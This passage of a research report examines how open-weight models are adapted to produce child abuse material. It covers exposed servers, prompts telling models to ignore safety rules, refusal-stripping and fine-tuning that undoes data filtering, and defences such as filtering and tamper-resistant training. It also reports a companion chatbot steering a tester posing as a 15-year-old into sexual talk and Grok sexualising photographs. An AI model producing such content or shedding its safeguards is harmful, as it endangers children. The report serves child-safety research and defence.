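People who run an open model on their own machine sometimes misconfigure the software and leave it accessible from the internet. These mistakes give researchers a rare view of uses that no company monitors.

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) searched for servers running one free program for language models. It found about 400 at any given time, and 117 of them exposed the text users had sent. On 50 of these, the last message was a standard test question, and another 44 had no recorded message. A handful held quizzes, public documents or analyses of software flaws. Three held long erotic role-plays, and two of them kept receiving new messages.

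UpGuard recorded the messages on the two active servers once a minute for 24 hours. After removing duplicates, it had 952, or about 40 an hour. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) rounds this to about 1,000 leaked prompts. The figure covers only those two servers, not all 117.

The company then grouped the messages by their first 100 characters, which gave 108 scenarios. Five of these (4.6%) involved fictional children aged between 7 and 12. This is a share of scenarios, not of messages or users, and one scenario alone produced 150 messages. The grouping is rough because it would merge two scenarios that opened with the same standard instructions and split one whose opening somebody had edited.

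UpGuard concluded that language models had greatly lowered the barrier to creating such content. Two servers can't show how common it is, and a cautious offender is unlikely to leave a server open. But UpGuard came across the material while checking for security mistakes, not while looking for child abuse, which would be surprising if hardly anyone used private models in this way. Greg Pollock, the company's research director, told WIRED that it could not identify the services behind the leaks, and that they were probably small and possibly run by individuals.

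The role-plays depended on long written character descriptions, so they are examples of models customised through prompts on unmonitored servers. Each of the three servers ran a different model, and UpGuard doesn't say whether anyone had changed the models' parameters.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a far larger scan that the security researchers ran with the company Censys. Over 293 days they found 175,108 hosts (machines they could reach over the internet) in 130 countries, all running another free program for open models. The researchers made 7.23 million observations through repeated checks, so their percentages have several different denominators. A Reuters report in Carrier Management adds results about system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave.

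| Finding | Result | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts seen more than 100 times | 13% | All hosts |
| Activity from those frequently seen hosts | Nearly 76% | All observations |
| Hosts seen only once | 36% | All hosts |
| Hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, including home internet | 56% | All hosts |
| Hosts offering models that can operate other software | Over 48% | All hosts |
| Hosts with standard prompts that tell the model to ignore safety rules | At least 201, or about 0.1% | All hosts, though many prompts were hidden |
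| Models with a readable system prompt | About a quarter | All models observed |
| Models whose prompt could enable harm | 7.5% | Models with a readable prompt |

The last two rows together mean that the researchers found a potentially harmful prompt on just under 2% of all the models they observed. They couldn't read the other prompts, which may have been better or worse, and they judged the prompts, not the conversations that followed. The potential harms included hacking, harassment, fraud and, "in some cases", child sexual abuse material. Neither SentinelLABS nor Carrier Management gives a number for child sexual abuse material, so neither the 175,108 hosts nor the 7.5% is a measure of it.

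Reuters also wrote that the researchers had identified hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails. These appear to involve customised prompts rather than altered parameters, since SentinelLABS describes at least 201 hosts with standard prompt templates. For the rest, the scan shows unmonitored deployment, most of which may be lawful. It also shows why complaints about such a machine often lead nowhere. The researchers could not classify the type of network for 19% of hosts, and many others were on home connections, where no provider can disable a model as a cloud company could.

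Of these cases, only the 2021 game has direct evidence that someone had changed the model's parameters, and that model was a closed one whose developer detected the abuse. Casper and colleagues' count of thousands of models with disabled safeguards shows that adapted text models are widely available, but it is unclear how often people who write or role-play child abuse use them.

### How text could harm children

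Abuse images harm the children they depict, because offenders can copy them indefinitely and use them to train new models. A wholly fictional story has no such victim, so any harm would have to come from its effect on the reader or from what someone does with the text. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give the most careful account of these two kinds of harm, but they wrote about images and reviewed other people's studies, so applying their account to text takes some inference.

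Role-play could serve as rehearsal because the user can try an approach, get an answer and try again, which a story doesn't allow. Pollock told WIRED that these exchanges look almost exactly like ordinary messaging, which is also how many offenders contact children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues use a model by the psychologist Michael Seto in which offending depends on motive, factors that weaken self-control, and opportunity. They argue that generated images can lower inhibition and reinforce sexual scripts, the patterns a person expects a sexual encounter to follow. An interactive character that always goes along with the user might have a stronger effect than an image, but no study cited here has measured this.

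The evidence on normalisation is a little better. Research suggests that people who use abuse images tend to play down the harm and seldom endorse abuse outright. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material gives them a ready excuse. They cite a British survey in which 40% of adults either thought AI-generated abuse material was legal or weren't sure. Other users can reinforce the excuse. Tangermann, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that dark-web communities around AI-generated material can attract hundreds of thousands of members. Text role-play is more solitary, though users can still see from a public catalogue of characters with a list of favourites that many others share their interest.

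Text models would do the most direct harm through grooming, because a model with its refusals removed could keep up many patient, convincing conversations at once. Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect that AI agents, which can act on their own, may come to automate attempts to contact children. They also note that many people who sexually extort children want money and run other scams, and that investigators and researchers have linked this extortion to self-harm and suicide. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use exposed servers to write spam and phishing messages at the owner's expense. Criminals could also use these servers to write messages to children, but SentinelLABS reports no such case, and none of these sources counts the children whom offenders have approached with a model's help.

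A model can also give offenders instructions. In February 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation obtained a text-only manual of more than 210 pages on extorting sexual images from children, whose author claimed to have used the methods successfully. The charity doesn't suggest that AI wrote it. The manual shows that offenders already write and share such guidance, and a model without refusals could also answer a reader's own questions. Offenders don't always need an adapted model. The charity's analysts found that offenders had received technical help from closed chatbots, which had not been adapted. A request for help with installing software looks harmless unless the chatbot knows the reason for it.

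The Internet Watch Foundation describes a test in which a companion chatbot steered an adult posing as a 15-year-old girl into sexual conversation. The chatbot flattered her, told her she was mature and then moved on to sexual questions, a sequence that resembles grooming. Someone had written the character to behave this way, so this is an example of customisation by prompt on a commercial service. The charity worries that such conversations blur children's sense of what is appropriate from an adult and make them more vulnerable to real abusers.

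### Whether fiction is a harmless outlet

Some people argue that generated fiction protects children by giving adults who are attracted to them an alternative that involves no child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the argument to philosophical work by Moen and Sterri in 2018, before modern image generators. Its two claims are that material made without a real child may not be harmful in itself, and that access to it may prevent some people from offending. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai in New York, told Weiss and Sternlicht that sex chatbots could have "an important protective value for real children". He was reluctant to regulate them, but said it was too soon for firm conclusions. The founder of the role-play site, who has a financial interest in the argument being true, also made it.

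The argument is stronger for text than for images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply largely that image generators were trained on records of real abuse, that offenders use them to depict real children, and that realistic fakes divert investigators from children in danger. A story about an invented child may involve none of these harms. The case against text therefore depends more on whether using it makes people more likely to offend.

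The main evidence for the outlet theory comes from studies of whole populations. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Diamond and others, one of several suggesting that wider access to pornography, including abuse material, may go together with lower rates of sexual offending. They note that these studies are natural experiments without controls. A country that changes its pornography laws may also be changing its policing, its courts and much else, and national crime rates can't show what any individual user did.

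The evidence against it comes mostly from people who already use abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation cites two surveys by the Finnish organisation Protect Children. In the 2021 survey of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing the material had made them think about seeking direct contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. In the 2022 survey of 1,546 people, 58% feared at least occasionally that their use could lead them to commit sexual acts against a child, and 10% said that, at least weekly, they had sought contact with children online after viewing abuse material or other illegal violent content. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that people in the second survey who viewed the material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact.

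The Internet Watch Foundation says these results demonstrate "a clear link" between viewing abuse material and lower inhibition. The results do show an association, and the respondents' own fears should be taken seriously. But the surveys have no comparison group of similar people who didn't view the material, and people who answered an anonymous survey on the dark web may not be typical. People with the strongest urges might both view more and seek more contact, even if viewing had no effect. The surveys also cover abuse imagery, not invented text.

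Many researchers believe that telling oneself "no one is harmed" makes offending easier, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the evidence for a direct link scant. They don't rule out that some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated abuse material, could help certain people avoid offending. But they reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, where a clinic measures the dose, because people use generated material in private and without limit. A role-play subscription also differs from treatment in that its seller earns more when customers keep coming back. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned Weiss and Sternlicht that companies can fine-tune such chatbots to be addictive.

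This evidence does not justify telling someone who is worried about their own behaviour that abusive role-play is safe, nor does it show how many offences such role-play causes or prevents. The theory that it serves as an outlet may hold for only some users, and a commercial site has no way to identify them and no reason to try.

A better study would follow people who are attracted to children and have not offended, such as those who contact prevention services. Over several years, it would record when each person used text role-play, looked for abuse images or tried to contact a child. If the outlet theory is right, people who take up role-play should later look for images and try to contact children less often than similar people who don't. If role-play leads to escalation, they should do both more often, with the increase coming after they started role-play. The researchers would need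 legal protection for what participants told them, or few participants would answer honestly.

It would be unethical to give people abusive material as an experiment, but a hosted service could test different ways of responding to users who seek it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. A company could show users different versions of such measures at random, then compare how many tried again and how many contacted a helpline. This would miss anyone who moved to a private model. Police could partly fill that gap with dated conversations from seized computers, which would show whether role-play came before or after an offender's first attempt to reach a child. Those computers also hold the model files, so investigators could compare them with the original releases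 and count how many offenders had used an adapted model.

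## How much adapting a model adds to what offenders can already do

The marginal risk of adapting a model, like that of releasing one, is what an offender can do with the adapted model beyond what they could have done without it. That depends on what other tools the offender has. Kamachee and colleagues write that before 2022, faking a convincing sexual image took skill with editing software, while early image generators often made pictures that were easy to recognise as synthetic. An adapted image model adds a great deal to what an offender could do with those tools, but it may add nothing for an offender who already has another adapted model.

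An unchanged open-weight model already gives an offender privacy, so evidence that offenders prefer open models doesn't by itself show that adaptation matters.

### The British counts

The most detailed figures on generated images and videos come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). It counted 8,029 items in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos the year before. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025. If both totals use the same definition, there were 7,007 items in 2024, and the number of still images fell from 6,994 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025.

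| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

Depending on the row of the table, the problem grew enormously, grew slightly or shrank. Analysts told the IWF that people making this material seemed to have moved from still images to video as new open video models appeared in 2025. The IWF doesn't record that shift, but it would explain why one number rose while the other fell.

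Still images have since increased again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The new figure excludes video, according to an October 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, the comparison overstates the longer-term growth. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 80% higher than in 2024.

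These counts of what analysts found depend on where they looked and what the public reported. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so the total could change because analysts visited different kinds of site, even if what offenders make stayed the same.

Other biases make the counts too low. Analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, so the Internet Watch Foundation expects that they record some realistic fakes as photographs. This error will probably become more common as fakes improve. Analysts also can't see what people keep offline or send through encrypted channels. To suggest how much the counts miss, the Foundation cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within a year.

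Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos they found in Category A, the most severe of three legal categories, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. One plausible reason is that a generator lets someone produce a scene that nobody has filmed. But analysts may also have found the AI videos in places where people trade the most extreme material.

None of these figures separates what offenders made with adapted models from what they made with unchanged ones. The closest evidence is about the supply of adapted models. In December 2025, analysts found 202 of them on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the faces of identified abuse victims, and others reproduced the faces of child actors, influencers and young sports celebrities. Elsewhere, threads for sharing models had drawn tens of thousands of views.

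The choice of subjects shows that adaptation has added most to offenders' ability to make images of particular children. An unchanged image model can't draw a particular private child from a written description, because it has never learned that child's face. A small, cheap adapter trained on pictures of the child makes this possible. Offenders have shared free adapters trained on records of the abuse of one survivor, now in her twenties, whom the Foundation calls Olivia. Each new image harms her again, and would have been much harder to make with older tools. The figure of 202 counts files, so it doesn't show how many people used each one or how many images they made.

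### The American reports

*Generative AI (GAI)*, by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), counts more than 400,000 reports to its CyberTipline with some link to generative AI in 2025, the latest year available, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million because it includes more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI division about possible abuse material in training data. Those reports contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim.

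The smaller total is also a mixture. NCMEC divides it as follows.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Use of AI on an abuse file, or to alter one, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| An attempt to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that a company found in training data | More than 12,000 |
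| A user who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, including through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to say how anyone used it | More than 200,000 |

About half of the reports therefore don't explain what the AI did. Fewer than one in 50 clearly concern someone who had generated or possessed the material, and the smallest category is the only one that mentions chat. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) adds that the figure counts tips, not separate victims or images.

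Companies submitted 99% of CyberTipline reports in 2025, so someone who runs an adapted model at home is unlikely to appear in the figures before sharing the results. The American count therefore mostly records misuse on monitored services. It shows that very large numbers of people try to misuse AI without the privacy of a downloaded model, but it can't measure what adaptation adds.

Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had marked just over 11,000. In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified children whom offenders had directly victimised with generated material. Many of the offenders knew the child and had direct access to them, so they could easily obtain ordinary photographs, which are all that many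 of the newer tools require.

### Which models people use for sexual content

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which models matter by counting how often each one appears in online communities. Counting images can't show this. They started with ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month from one large host. They looked at more than 50 websites, applications and chat groups, but most gave no usable counts. They kept six discussion forums (three for sexual content), a large site for sharing models and videos, and an archive of that site's models.

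For each model, they divided its share of the sexual search results by its share of the non-sexual ones. A ratio above 1 means the model appears disproportionately often in sexual contexts.

On the forums, two of the ten models accounted for 86% of the sexual results but only 40% of the others. Dividing each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the others gives ratios of 2.54 and 1.90. The model with the higher ratio also led on the sharing site and its archive, with 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the rest. Among finished videos, it accounted for 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the others, a ratio of only 1.04. A third model had a ratio of 0.04 on the forums and 2.33 among the shared models. The study gives good evidence that a few models dominate, but much weaker evidence about which ones attract sexual use in particular.

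The searches covered sexual content in general, not child abuse material. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for sexual content is informative about its use for non-consensual images. That is reasonable for casual misuse of photographs of classmates or celebrities. It is less certain for people on hidden forums, who may choose different tools and whose discussions the study didn't cover. A search result also shows only that a model was mentioned, not that it was used, and a model that is difficult to use might attract more questions.

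Their comparison of three generations of one image model is more informative about adaptation. Users could have fine-tuned the filtered second generation to restore the missing sexual content, but few did. On the sharing site, the researchers found 186 adapted versions labelled as sexual for the second generation, compared with 37,075 for the first and 19,015 for the third.

Part of this drop reflects the filtered generation's general unpopularity. The researchers' ratios imply that people made only about 930 non-sexual versions of it, compared with about 76,000 of its predecessor. Sexual versions fell about 200-fold and non-sexual ones about 80-fold, so allowing for that unpopularity leaves a reduction in sexual versions of about 2.5-fold. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may also have contributed.

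Users who wanted sexual images could keep using the old model, which was simpler than fine-tuning the filtered one to produce them. People seem to have found fine-tuning worth the trouble mainly when the model already did most of what they wanted. So one filtered release may have changed which model people used more than it reduced the number of sexual images they made. If every capable model had been filtered, users would have had to adapt one to get the images, and adaptation would have added much more to what they could do.

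### Grok and the people who avoid it

The study's only closed model was Grok Imagine, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Kamachee and colleagues added it for comparison because xAI deliberately allows it to make sexual videos. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussion in their forum sample, but its ratio was 0.58, compared with 1.39 and 1.04 for the two leading open models. From these data, collected in November 2025, one could have concluded at the time that a closed service attracted relatively little sexual use even when its owner permitted it.

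From late December 2025, people used Grok's image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of others without their consent. One researcher counted 7,751 such images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that the images showed children as well as women. The hourly count was almost as high as the IWF's count of realistic AI-generated abuse material for all of 2025, although the two figures measure different things, since many of the Grok images showed adults and a sexualised image isn't always illegal. The episode shows that large-scale abuse can happen without an adapter or a downloaded model when millions of people have access to a capable tool with weak safeguards.

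The episode weakens the case for treating adaptation as the main danger, but it doesn't make closed and open models equivalent. NBC News reported that Musk's social network X restricted some of the images after a public outcry, although Grok would still make them. The operator was slow to act, but it could still intervene and keep records of who had asked for what.

Some offenders avoid closed services because of those records. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, some dark-web forums go beyond warnings and ban members who try to make abuse material with cloud services such as Grok Imagine. These offenders don't see a permissive closed service as a substitute for a private model, so Grok does little to reduce what open models add for them.

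It is harder to judge how many offenders think this way, because the evidence comes from forums where people discuss how to avoid arrest, and their members are likely to be more careful than most. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of attempts to generate abuse material from uploaded files show that many others aren't careful. There are probably many casual users who take whatever is easiest, and a smaller, overlapping group who put privacy first and will learn to run a model at home to get it.

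### Models that need no adapter

Newer tools may also be making adaptation less important for offenders who do use open models. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that a single application can now do what used to take several tools and some expertise. It says apps that once only "undressed" a still photograph can now turn a publicly available picture of someone into a sexual video.

These tools reduce the advantage adapters had with particular children. If an application accepts a photograph directly, the user no longer has to train anything to obtain a likeness. An adapter might still give more consistent results over many images, but it would improve on something already possible.

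Some of the adaptation may now be hidden inside applications built on modified models. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to such an application may be relying on an adapter without knowing it. So even if fewer offenders train their own models, the number who benefit from adapted ones may not have fallen.

Skill still matters. The IWF says that many of the AI-generated images and videos its analysts see come from powerful hardware and complex methods that can take months to master. That seems to conflict with its account of applications that need minimal effort, but the two accounts may describe different producers. Some may be hobbyists who take pride in realism, while others want a picture of somebody they know. Adapting a model probably still adds a good deal for the hobbyists, but it now adds little for the others beyond what ready-made applications offer.

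### Text and the Apertus comparison

For text, one developer has made almost exactly the comparison needed to assess marginal risk. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open language models from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Before release, the team removed the refusals from its own models and used requests based on Swiss court cases to test whether they would assist sexual abuse, including abuse of children. The modified versions complied no better than modified models of the same size that anyone could already download.

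This is the right comparison for a decision about release, because it shows whether offenders would gain anything they don't already have once someone strips out the refusals, as people have done with thousands of other models. However, the evidence is thin. The developers report their own finding in one sentence, without figures, so readers can't tell whether the modified models all complied with nearly every request or all failed at most of them. "No better than the rest" would be reassuring if they mostly failed, but rather bleak if they mostly complied.

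The finding also does not show how much adaptation itself adds. Xu and colleagues found that, without modification, Apertus 1.5 refused such requests much more reliably than Apertus 1.0 and about as often as other popular open models of its size. If it refuses most requests before modification and few afterwards, removing the refusals would add a great deal for someone whose only model was Apertus, but Apertus would still add nothing for someone who already had another modified model.

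An overall comparison of models could also hide differences between languages. The developers trained the first Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages and tested the new one in five. A modified model might comply no more often than other models but write far more natural messages in a language they handle badly. It would then give an offender trying to approach children who speak that language more help than the other models do.

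Removing a model's refusals probably helps offenders more with some tasks than with others. A model that refuses to write sexual role-play about children may still produce it in response to a carefully worded character description. A friendly message to a child may not trigger a refusal at all, in which case modification adds little. Modification would add most for explicit requests for advice on coercing a child, which a well-trained model should refuse however the user phrases them. No published figures compare these three tasks.

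### How "nothing added" can add up

Judging each new model only against its predecessors, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, can let every release pass while all of them together do great harm. Let H(S) stand for the harm that offenders can do with a set of tools S. The marginal risk of a new model *m* is then

H(S with *m*) − H(S).

If two modified models, A and B, are equally useful to an offender, the harm might be 0 when neither is available and 100 when one or both are. B's developer, comparing it with A, would calculate that B adds 100 − 100 = 0. A's developer could later make the same calculation, since withdrawing A would no longer reduce the harm. Each model would appear to add nothing, even though the two together account for all the harm. A's contribution would have been measured as 100 only if A had been tested on the day of its release, before B existed.

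If we add up the marginal risks of all releases, each measured on its own release date, the sum must equal the total harm. So if there is any harm, at least one release must have added to it. Either an early release contributed most of the harm, or later ones contributed amounts too small for their developers to notice.

Small contributions from each new model are easy to miss, but they add up. Suppose modified models comply with 40% of a set of harmful requests, and each new release raises this by two percentage points. If a developer tests the new model and the previous one on 200 requests each, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about five points, so a two-point rise would look like no change. After 20 such releases, compliance has reached 80%, although every developer has honestly reported that its model was no worse than what already existed.

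Redundant models also do harm by making earlier mistakes harder to correct. If only one model were useful for abuse, deleting it from its host would inconvenience offenders who hadn't saved a copy. Portnoff counts more than 500 in use for abuse imagery, so deleting one achieves very little. A release that adds nothing to what offenders can do today may still help them after the next round of removals.

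If developers compared each model with the best tools available on an agreed past date, the results would show the total increase from many small steps. This fixed baseline wouldn't solve the problem of two equally capable models, because either developer could still correctly say that withholding its own model would change little. Only a rule that applied to all developers at once could address that, and it wouldn't remove the models already in circulation.

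### A comparison that would settle the question

An experiment is still needed to separate the effects of privacy, adaptation and the new release. Testers with legal authority would give the same tasks to a closed service, an unchanged open model, the same model after adaptation, and the best adapted model available on a fixed earlier date. Comparing the new model before and after adaptation would show what adaptation adds, and comparing the adapted version with the older model would show what the release adds. Testers would need to record whether each task succeeded and how much time and skill it took, because an adapter that saves an expert one evening matters less than one that lets a beginner do something new.

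Such a test would show only what offenders could do, so a hotline could also track what they actually do. Each month it could search the same places for the same number of hours and draw a random sample of the new images it found. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that some files still carry a record of the model and adapters used to make them. Careful offenders delete these records, so investigators would have to check the results against seized computers. But even incomplete monthly figures would show whether the share of images made with adapters was rising or falling.

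The best test would come when a large host removed its abusive adapters. If adaptation adds a lot, the monthly searches should then find fewer new images, with the steepest fall in images of particular children. If it adds little, the number of new images should stay about the same, and the records in the files should show that people had switched to other tools.

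## Whether a released model can be made to resist harmful fine-tuning

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, bad actors can disable a model's safeguards by training it further on harmful examples. Before release, a developer can make this harder by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, training the finished model so that harmful fine-tuning works badly, or trying to erase an ability the model has already learned. The best results so far are for hazardous biology. Child abuse is a harder case because a model can produce abusive content by combining knowledge that has legitimate uses.

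Researchers usually measure resistance by the number of training steps a model withstands. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, made after it has processed a handful of examples. The results depend heavily on who does the testing. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues put the best result at several hundred when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence.

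### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning harmful information, so that an attacker would have to teach the model that information from scratch. Refusal training only teaches a model to withhold what it has already learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of whether a language model can be made to resist harmful fine-tuning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models and removed documents about dangerous biology for others.

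The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then be used to identify which of the rest were actually hazardous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

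The team tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In the existing question set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no loss.

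The team then attacked its own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid the protection applied after training. Partly because of this work, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models safer after modification.

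Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A second defence, circuit-breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful topics. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

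The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material. The biology documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

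Filtering training data doesn't always work, even for removing scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about what they remove for anyone to explain why results differ.

### Why the biology result may not carry over

Knowledge of how to alter a virus comes from a small set of specialised documents, so a developer can filter it out of the training data with little loss to most users. Filtering is harder for sexual content about children, because a model can produce it by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult sexual content. Thorn advises keeping images of children apart from adult content for this reason. To prevent the combination by filtering, a developer has to remove at least one of these two kinds of material, both of which are ordinary in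 training data.

Attackers can also easily replace missing training data when it is as common as pictures of children. The high price of specialist data, which O'Brien and colleagues hoped would deter attackers, offers no protection in this case.

Two other groups had trained language models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to mislead with hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that don't depend on such facts, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. A model may even need exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*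 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern, with filtering apparently more effective against help with weapons than against offensive text.

By this reasoning, filtering should do little against most textual abuse. A model that can write about children's everyday lives and can also write adult erotica already has the knowledge needed for an abusive story. Grooming messages rely on warmth, flattery and patience, which a model learns from harmless conversations. Filtering might do more against requests for specialised advice, such as how to avoid detection by the police, which depends on particular facts. But I know of no principle that guarantees this, and the biology experiments didn't test it.

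Casper and colleagues suggest a related defence for factual requests, teaching a model false information about how to obtain abuse material. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar in biology by adding documents full of deliberate errors to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

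### What happens when developers filter images

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the composition problem directly. They removed children from the training data, rather than sexually explicit material, because it is easier to say who is under 18 than to define sexually explicit conduct. An earlier developer had removed all people from a model's training data, which stopped the model from depicting people, but few users would want such a model.

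The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children, which examined the picture, its caption or both. The best one found 94% of the images that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images that didn't. Commercial image models are often trained on billions of pictures. If 7% of two billion pictures show children, a filter that misses 6% of those 140 million leaves 8.4 million in the training data.

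The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections. They used a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for abuse material. Both combine a child with a second concept that the model has learned separately. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses.

If a model succeeds with probability *r* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

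1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Creţu and colleagues found that the filtered models took at most 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies that more than one attempt in five succeeded. The model trained on the larger collection took fewer attempts than the other. This is a discouraging sign for commercial models trained on far more data.

Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children in the images from seven or eight to about 15. Further training reversed more than half of this increase. It also returned the number of attempts to the unfiltered model's level on one collection, and to one above that level on the other.

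Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to the likeness of a particular child. This part of the study covered only three children, and its five raters came from the research group. But it concerns the use for which adapters have helped offenders most.

A better detector of children in training images wouldn't solve the problem for open models. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing an existing model on a cartoon creature introduced only after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the creature, but after fine-tuning, 87 out of 100 images showed the creature wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

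Filtering children out of the training data also has side effects. A model trained on one filtered collection became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. Requests for a mother produced older women. A more precise filter fixed some of these distortions and caused others. A company might accept such distortions to make a model safer, but these results suggest that fine-tuning removes the protection.

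The other option is to filter out adult content. The best evidence comes from Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of three generations of one image model. People made far fewer sexual adaptations of the filtered generation, and the difference in finished images was even larger. Searches for three terms on a large sharing site returned 128 results for the filtered generation, compared with at least 179,000 for its predecessor and 300,000 for its successor. However, Creţu and colleagues cite later studies that obtained explicit images from the filtered model.

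The filtering hurt the developer commercially. Users complained that the filtered model was prudish and poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The developer appears to have resumed training on adult content for the next generation. If only one company filters its training data, it risks losing users to its competitors.

A developer's statement that it has filtered its data is weak evidence on its own. The developer of one popular video model wrote a single sentence about filtering inappropriate content, but Kamachee and colleagues found that the model was still a leading choice for making sexual videos.

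A text filter aimed at adult content may also remove sex education, medical advice and survivors' accounts of abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and compared seven filtering methods on samples of web text. The methods differed widely in what they classified as harmful and had a systematic negative effect on women. A child-safety filter with the same fault might remove writing by some of the people it was meant to protect.

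### Training a model to withstand an attack

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards harder to remove, even if the model has learned harmful information. The usual method is to simulate an attack during training and reward the model for remaining safe afterwards.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces one such method, called PATCHER. It alternates between attack and defence. In the attack stage, a copy of the model goes through several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers subtract the original weights from the altered ones, and the difference, δ, records where the attack moved the model. In the defence stage they train the original model to minimise

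L(θ) = α · ℓ(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · ℓ(θ).

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. The loss ℓ falls as the model gives a higher probability to safe answers to harmful requests. The first term measures how safe the model would be after the attack, and the second measures how safe it is as released. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts.

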